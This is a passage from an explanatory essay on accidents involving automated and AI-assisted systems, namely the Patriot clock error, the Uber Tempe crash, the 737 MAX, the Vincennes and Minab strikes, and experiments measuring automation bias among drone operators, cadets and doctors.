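3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated that this moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would have been about 575 metres. Either figure is at least four times the shift at which the system would lose a Scud, about 137 metres, which it reached after only 20 hours.

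Engineers designed the Patriot to protect Europe from aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected it to run for only a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection, so a tiny clock error would hardly matter. In the Gulf War, the Army used it to stop missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft, and left it running in fixed positions for days.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack, when Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so the system would reach 50%, the point at which it lost its target, after 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long. They wrote a software correction and, on 21 February, warned users that very long run times could cause trouble, but did not say how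 long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. An instruction to restart it every few hours would have kept the error small, though each restart would have left a brief gap in the defence. Even then, the battery might have fired and missed. GAO's findings therefore explain why it did not engage the Scud, but they do not prove that the soldiers would otherwise have lived.

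### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The sequence below comes from the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
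|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
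| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. It was not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the evidence that she was steadily crossing the road. Discarding the positions may have seemed harmless because a car and a bicycle move differently.

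The software in Uber's self-driving test car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the system was prone to false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, though the figures don't show how many followed sudden braking. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If braking within the design's limits could no longer prevent a crash, the car would sound an alert and slow gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

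By the time the delay began, the car could no longer stop within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The earlier confusion mattered more. Under those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was still about 50 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then could have let it stop just in time.

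The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

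The investigators named the Uber operator's distraction as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. The investigators also listed Uber's poor safety culture, its weak supervision of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Uber could review videos of its operators but rarely did.

Before resuming tests, Uber changed the frequency of its radars, agreed with Volvo which braking command should take priority, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay, and reported no increase in false alarms at up to 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber was testing its own correction on a case it already knew about, so the result is little evidence of how the car would handle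 an unfamiliar situation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, which tended to lift the nose in some unusual manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing wanted the new plane to handle like the old one so that pilots would need little retraining. The first version of MCAS made small adjustments and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, where it had to move the tail much further, and let it act on a single sensor that measured the angle of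 the wing to the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings.

Boeing judged this acceptable because pilots already had a procedure for switching off a tail motor that ran when it shouldn't. It assumed they would recognise the problem and react within seconds. But the faulty sensor also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and a disagreement between airspeed readings. MCAS also acted differently from the failure that procedure covered, because it paused when the pilots corrected it and started again five seconds later. The Lion Air pilots corrected it more than 20 times. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the pilots were trying to diagnose a system they had never been told about.

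A different crew had recovered from the same fault on the same plane the day before. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the tail motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's revised version compares the two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a high angle, and never pushes the nose down further than pilots can counter with the control column. Comparing the two sensors, which were already on the plane, would probably have prevented both crashes.

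### When people are the last safeguard

In each case the designers relied on an assumption about people or their surroundings: an operator would edit slowly, a missile battery would soon move, a pedestrian would use a crosswalk, or a pilot would react in a few seconds. These assumptions usually held, so ordinary use gave little warning that they could fail. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first overdose there.

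Several designers also removed or weakened a safeguard because another seemed to make it unnecessary. AECL trusted its software to replace interlocks, Uber trusted an operator to replace automatic braking, and Boeing trusted pilots to make up for its reliance on one sensor. The remaining safeguard then had a harder job. In Tempe, for example, removing the second operator increased the demands on the first.

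*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out conditions for controlling a process that help explain why the human backups failed. A controller needs a goal, the ability to change what is happening, a way to observe it and a sound model of how it works. The Therac-25 operator could stop treatment but could not see the patient or an accurate dose reading. The Patriot crew could restart their system but did not know they needed to. The Lion Air pilots had the right switches but no accurate model of what was moving the tail.

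The Tempe operator met these conditions better than the others, and her task was physically possible. Relying on her was still a poor safeguard, because people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seems reliable, and criticised Uber for failing to prepare for it. Hoffmann describes a worse arrangement, in which some cars with driver assistance handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

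### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, the parts can interact in ways nobody foresees (interactive complexity), and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene (tight coupling). Small faults that are harmless alone will eventually combine. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow concluded that society should abandon the most dangerous of these systems, including nuclear power.

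Nancy Leveson, the engineer who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, treats accidents as failures of control. In her approach, as Dobbe explains it, designers identify the states the system must never enter and make sure something keeps it out of them, such as a physical barrier, an operating rule or a regulator. They do not have to predict every chain of events that could end in a death. Parts that all work as designed can still be dangerous together. The Tempe car, for example, reported no sensor or system failure.

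Leveson and Perrow agree on more than this contrast suggests. Leveson and Turner write that "there is always another software bug", and they think relying on finding every bug is a mistake. They recommend designing the system so that no single error can be catastrophic. The Therac-20 supports this approach, since its circuits prevented harm from a bug that nobody knew existed.

Other details of the cases support Perrow. Boeing added MCAS to make the plane's handling more predictable, but it became the source of the danger. Uber switched off one safety system because it might interfere with another. US commanders in the Gulf War chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders used the recorders and found the clock error. Yet people later found fairly simple fixes for all three machines, which suggests that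 these particular accidents were avoidable.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who knows how an accident happened can usually think of something that would have stopped it, whereas Perrow's claim is about combinations of failures that nobody has thought of yet. The long decline in the rate of fatal airline crashes is better evidence for Leveson, because investigation and redesign have made airliners much safer even though they are complex and leave pilots little time to react. But those lessons took decades of accidents to learn, and a new technology starts without them.

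For AI, much depends on whether a simple device can recognise the dangerous state. Detecting that a turntable is in the wrong place takes only a switch and no knowledge of cancer. No equally simple switch can detect a pedestrian, so a backup for a self-driving car's vision has to solve much the same problem as the system it checks. The backup can still help if it fails in different situations. Dobbe adds that building firm safety limits into a trained model is notoriously hard, and recommends safeguards outside the model, such as restricting where people use it. A low speed limit protects a pedestrian even if the software mistakes her for a bicycle.

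### Counting incidents

Investigators have studied only a few accidents this closely, so some researchers look for patterns in large collections of shorter reports. In work for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann separates intended from unintended harm and divides each into three mechanisms. Intended harm comes from systems built to do harm, from misuse and from attacks on AI systems. Unintended harm comes from AI failures, failures of human oversight and what Hoffmann calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage because of how it fits into its surroundings.

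Integration harm is easy to miss because nothing malfunctions. After Chicago's police adopted a gunshot detection system, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. An evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach 911 callers. Testing how accurately the system recognised gunshots would not have revealed the delay.

In a random sample of 200 incidents from a public database, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. One incident can involve several mechanisms, and the Tempe crash would count as both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. The sample covers all kinds of harm, so it does not show that AI failures cause the largest share of deaths.

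In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents. Robots were the largest of five categories, with more than 50 incidents, including well over 30 fatal accidents involving self-driving or partly self-driving vehicles. About 15 involved robotic weapons or other military systems. The other four categories were essential services, such as policing and healthcare; dangerous guidance, such as bad navigation directions; recommendations on social media and shopping sites; and companion chatbots.

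Tuovinen calls the findings tentative. One person sorted the incidents, and the searches would have missed reports that lacked the chosen keywords. Many of the robots had no AI, and humans often controlled them remotely. Most of the vehicle accidents involved Teslas, but in many it was unclear whether the driver-assistance system was switched on. Teslas also made up a large share of the cars with such systems, so the count does not show that they were more dangerous than other makes. In some of the chatbot and social media cases, it is uncertain whether the system contributed to the death.

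Neither these collections nor detailed investigations can give a failure rate, because they leave out the uses that ended safely. Investigations of ten deaths could look the same whether the deaths came from 1,000 treatments, which would be a scandal, or from 10 million, which might be a great improvement on the alternative.

The number of failures is uncertain too, because people do not always recognise them. A woman treated on Yakima's Therac-25 in December 1985 developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL insisted that its machine could not have caused the injury, and the staff recorded the cause as unknown. They identified it as an overdose only after the second patient's accident, more than a year later, so a count of Therac-25 failures made in 1986 would have left her out.

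## Military investigations: deciding in haste on a machine's information

The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed by not firing. In three other cases, US forces fired at the wrong target, with people at least formally in charge of the decision. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and cruise missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026. Each time, the people responsible were in a hurry and relied on information that a machine had collected or sorted.

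### The USS Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, where military and civilian planes shared the airport.

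The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from its role. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it, which would be automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who have run experiments on this bias, say the crew rejected correct information from Aegis.

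Readers can check both accounts against the official investigation. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Rear Admiral Fogarty (1988) reconstructed the flight second by second from the ship's data tapes. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit. Its transponder, which answers radio queries with an identifying code, sent code 6760 throughout in the mode that civilian aircraft use, and Aegis recorded only that code.

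The F-14 label came from a crew member's mistake with a separate readout. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and queried its transponder. The symbol on his screen moved with the plane, but the query had to be moved by hand, and he left it aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The readout briefly showed a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced an F-14, and another crew member attached that label to the airliner on the large shared screen.

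Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Crootof adds that the crew overlooked hard evidence, such as the fact that a fighter is half the size of an airliner. But according to Fogarty, the ship's radar operators could not tell an aircraft's size.

The crew's second mistake was about the plane's altitude. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to read it from a small console display. In the last minute before the captain fired, a petty officer reported that the plane was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed this on without checking his own display. He later testified that the data "doesn't mean anything" to him because he "reacted to people" he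 considered reliable. Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, the "scenario fulfilment" that Arkin hopes robots would avoid.

Neither scholarly account is quite right. Crootof is right that a false label on a shared screen misled people, but a person had put it there, and nothing distinguished it from information the system had generated. Kahn and colleagues are right that the system's own data were correct, but "rejected" suggests that the senior officers considered those data. They mostly did not look at them and instead trusted colleagues, one of whom had misread a machine.

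Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis's data. Crowe doubted this, because an unidentified plane had left a shared airfield, flown straight towards the ship during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings, and a climbing plane could still attack. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command (Centcom), thought the false report of a descent might have been decisive. The captain had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes, and Crist estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide. The plane's silence was weak evidence of hostile intent, because its pilots were busy with the climb and probably weren't monitoring the civilian distress frequency. The warnings also didn't clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for.

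The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same plane, and their captain judged that it was no threat. Two of the crew recalled identifying it as a commercial flight. The comparison is rough, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the plane was not heading straight for her, so her crew had an easier task. Still, a correct judgement was evidently possible with the information and time available.

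The tapes also showed that some of the Vincennes' crew had misremembered what happened. Several recalled the plane at about 7,800 feet. It did pass that height, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The Pentagon first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without an automatic record, that account might have gone uncorrected.

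Fogarty recommended studying whether to add an option to show altitude on the large screens and a query that follows the selected plane. Either might have interrupted the chain of mistakes, and both are much smaller changes than replacing the crew's judgement with a machine's.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

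A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that the Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to study each target. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

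When real targets are that rare, a large share of the alarms from even a very accurate detector are false. Suppose a system recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly plane in 2,000 for a missile. If it meets 2,000 missiles and 2,000 planes, it raises about one false alarm and 2,000 real ones. If it meets 10 missiles and 40,000 planes, it raises about 20 false alarms and 10 real ones, so an alarm is wrong two times in three. An operator who trusts every alarm would do well in the first case and very badly in the second, even though the software is the same.

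The actual figures show the same effect. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, a rate the Army called unacceptable. That percentage matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

The crews also lacked the information and training they needed to question the software. Allied aircraft carried transponders to identify themselves, but the Defense Science Board found that this system performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Communication with other radars was weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft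 had weakened.

British investigators reached similar conclusions about the Tornado. The Register (2004) reports that they linked its loss to a failure of the plane's identification system, and described the US crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as writing that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew may have the authority to stop the system but has no basis for deciding when to do so.

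These findings are less detailed than those on the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would also require different software, displays and training. Only adding an approval button would not have given crews the information they lacked. *Machine Failing* (2024) links both the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to the way the military buys and develops software. It notes that the Navy at first blamed the crew for a 2017 collision that killed 10 sailors on the USS John McCain, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

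### How a school became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. It is based largely on unnamed officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

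The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation that Military Times cites. But the main US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

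At least one American, an intelligence analyst, had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a system not connected to the targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, while its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The article also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, the pictures were taken after the playground appeared, and newer images may not have been needed to spot the mistake.

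The outdated entry went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources for military planners. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists the Maven Smart System's three main functions as generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage afterwards. The system also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since barred as a supplier. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets, but Military Times says it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

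Military Times also cites Pentagon figures from 2024, in which Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures probably have little to do with Minab. Maven started from a record that already listed the site as military, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The available accounts don't suggest that Maven misidentified the school as a barracks from an image.

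US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven did much of that work in several minutes. People still had to review the results, and The New Indian Express reports that they had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had just over four minutes for each. Centcom, which ran the operation, had more than one reviewer, so the real time per target is unknown, but any serious check of a site's history would have had to compete for reviewers' time with hundreds of others.

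Centcom's team for looking out for civilians did not review the site. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Planners were not required to consult the team, but in recent years they had routinely done so. Officials told Bloomberg that the omission resulted partly from the cuts and partly from a decision to leave the team out of planning. They did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

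The number of deaths remains uncertain. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a UN mission's count of 157. Military Times had earlier given at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives over 170, Defense One 175, and Crootof at least 175. The lower figures are mostly more recent, from September and October, but these accounts don't explain the difference.

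### Human error or reliance on AI?

Former military officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who compile target lists and failed to notice the school. They said military AI was mostly helping to find moving or unknown targets, whereas this was a fixed site on a list the US had built over decades. Klare likewise cites officials who told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

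Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon investigation gave Bloomberg a more complicated explanation. They said some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why the personnel expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

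These explanations can all be true. Someone failed to update a record, which is a human error. Maven may have processed that record exactly as Palantir designed it to. Staff may still have checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. This would be an unusual kind of automation bias, because they would have relied on the absence of a warning about a problem the software was never built to detect. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract terms.

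The September account is better evidence of what the investigators found than the March one, because its sources took part in the investigation. But those sources were unnamed, could share only part of what they knew, and may have wanted to spread the blame. Palantir and anyone who approved the target have an interest in denying fault.

Crootof objects to the choice between blaming people and blaming AI. She argues that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed, with or without AI, and that the Pentagon had abandoned practices meant to prevent this kind of mistake. UN investigators said in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If they are right, the attack was closer to recklessness than to an unforeseeable accident,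 even if nobody meant to hit a school.

The Pentagon's own report could settle several of these questions, but it was apparently still unpublished in early December. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Pentagon staff heard in October that the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

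Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how highly Maven ranked the site, or whether it displayed the age of the intelligence. They don't know who approved the strike, how long the reviewers spent on it or what images they saw. They also don't know whether Centcom carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision. That seems likely, since Pentagon policy requires people to select targets, but that person may not have had any real chance of noticing the mistake.

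### Would more automation have helped?

Some people conclude from Minab that the military used too little AI. Albergotti argues that a closer automated look at satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Experts quoted by The Decoder suggest checking each target against public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Palantir has since given Maven a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already caught some anomalies.

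This argument is strong for Minab because the evidence was public and a computer could have searched for it in seconds. Unlike a tired analyst, a program can run the same check on the thousandth target as on the first. If it needlessly flagged 5% of 1,000 military sites, people would have to examine 50 extra cases, a modest amount of work to avoid a strike on a school.

As with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, catching a known mistake is little evidence of how a check would perform on other sites. Many civilian buildings have no website, and some military ones have misleading descriptions online. Centcom would also have to give people time to examine the flags and let them delay a strike. A new check could make matters worse if staff assumed that anything it didn't flag was safe to strike, as some reportedly did with Maven.

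### What the human approvals were worth

Several people reviewing a target are much more likely to catch a mistake if they use different evidence. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing that a record is wrong. If their chances are independent, all five will miss it only once in 32 cases. If all five rely on the same record and look at nothing else, the fifth is no more likely to find the mistake than the first. The New Indian Express describes something close to this at Minab, where analysts, lawyers and commanders all worked from the same false assumption. On the Vincennes, the petty officer and the senior adviser had separate displays, but the adviser repeated what he heard, so the captain got the same opinion from both men.

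In both cases, people also acted on information that did not fit the target. On the Vincennes, the identification supervisor linked the airliner to a code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The database entry for Minab described what the site had been years before. Showing people where each piece of information came from and when someone had last confirmed it would have been more useful than more accurate sensors, which would not have fixed either problem.

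The cases differed more in time pressure. The captain of the Vincennes had to decide as a plane approached, and a Patriot crew facing a real missile has even less time. The building at Minab had been standing for years. The deadline there came from a decision to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, and commanders could have left doubtful sites until later. Surprise may have been a good military reason to strike Iran's most dangerous weapons at once, but it doesn't show that every site on the list had to be hit at the same time.

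These cases do not prove that removing people would have saved lives. A fully automatic Patriot would still have misclassified the two aircraft, and automatic approval of Maven's list would still have included the school. The captain of the Vincennes refused a request to fire when the plane was 20 miles away, so human judgement did delay the attack. Investigators also have little reason to study strikes that a reviewer cancelled. People made similar mistakes before Maven. Crootof cites research finding that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so a fair test of AI targeting must compare it with that record.

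## Experiments on people who check a machine's urgent advice

Experimenters control the advice and know the right answer, so they can test how time pressure and a machine's advice affect people's judgement. Investigators cannot rerun the Minab strike to see whether reviewers with more time, or without Maven, would have noticed the school. In most experiments, people make a judgement, hear what a machine recommends and then decide whether to change their minds. Researchers measure automation bias by how often people follow wrong advice, and some also measure algorithm aversion by how often people reject right advice.

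### Simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 558 people played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible but able to process such images, although its advice was random.

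In the first study, 135 students in a laboratory changed their answer 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 American adults taking part online changed theirs 67% of the time. In the rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first study and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot agreed with people in the other half of the rounds, and they then almost always kept their answer, so accuracy over the whole game fell by roughly half as much.

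A machine that displayed its verdict in a text box changed people's answers 65% of the time, and a humanlike robot had only slightly more influence. People changed their answers more readily if they thought the robot was intelligent. They were more reluctant to change them if they had first identified civilians, so they resisted advice to kill more than advice to hold fire.

Participants had some reason to follow the robot. The symbol had vanished, nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing, and those who deferred had rated their own confidence at about 50 out of 100. People who feel they are guessing have little reason to overrule a partner that seems competent. The study also had no human adviser, so it cannot show that people defer more to a robot than to another person. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military targeting. Even so, many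 participants abandoned judgements that were more accurate than chance to follow advice that was no better than random.

### West Point cadets and the public

A second experiment did include human advisers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference in either group. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be trust in any second opinion.

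Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

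Even the higher figures understate the problem, because people who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to change their answers. If practice scores fairly indicate how often people were right at first, cadets abandoned roughly a tenth of their correct answers after wrong advice, and members of the public abandoned roughly a third.

Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct advice in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures are probably far too high. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so they would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers counted advice as followed only if someone changed their answer, so they apparently recorded people who were right from the start, and whom the AI agreed with,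 as rejecting its advice.

The cadets' advantage is also hard to explain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, which gave them a stronger basis for resisting bad advice. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance.

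The gap between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. These future officers resisted bad advice fairly well, but the study doesn't establish that their training was the reason.

### Doctors given wrong answers

For a trial in Pakistan, researchers recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of them, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

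In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average.

No group in this trial worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Other experiments also measured how people performed without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved alone.

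Most AI advice is better than that, and rejecting it also causes mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors abandoned the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right at first and the AI was wrong. They did not adopt the AI's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong at first.

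The doctors therefore made each kind of mistake at almost the same rate, about 35% of the time. Rejecting good advice led to more wrong answers than accepting bad advice only because the AI was right more often than it was wrong in these disagreements. Training doctors simply to be more sceptical could easily make their decisions worse. But the same number of wrong answers could do different amounts of harm, because one might delay a cream for a rash and another might miss a melanoma.

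The sources the AI cited had a strong influence. Doctors kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported a wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random, so a doctor who was already half persuaded may have read a source more generously.

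### Ten seconds to decide

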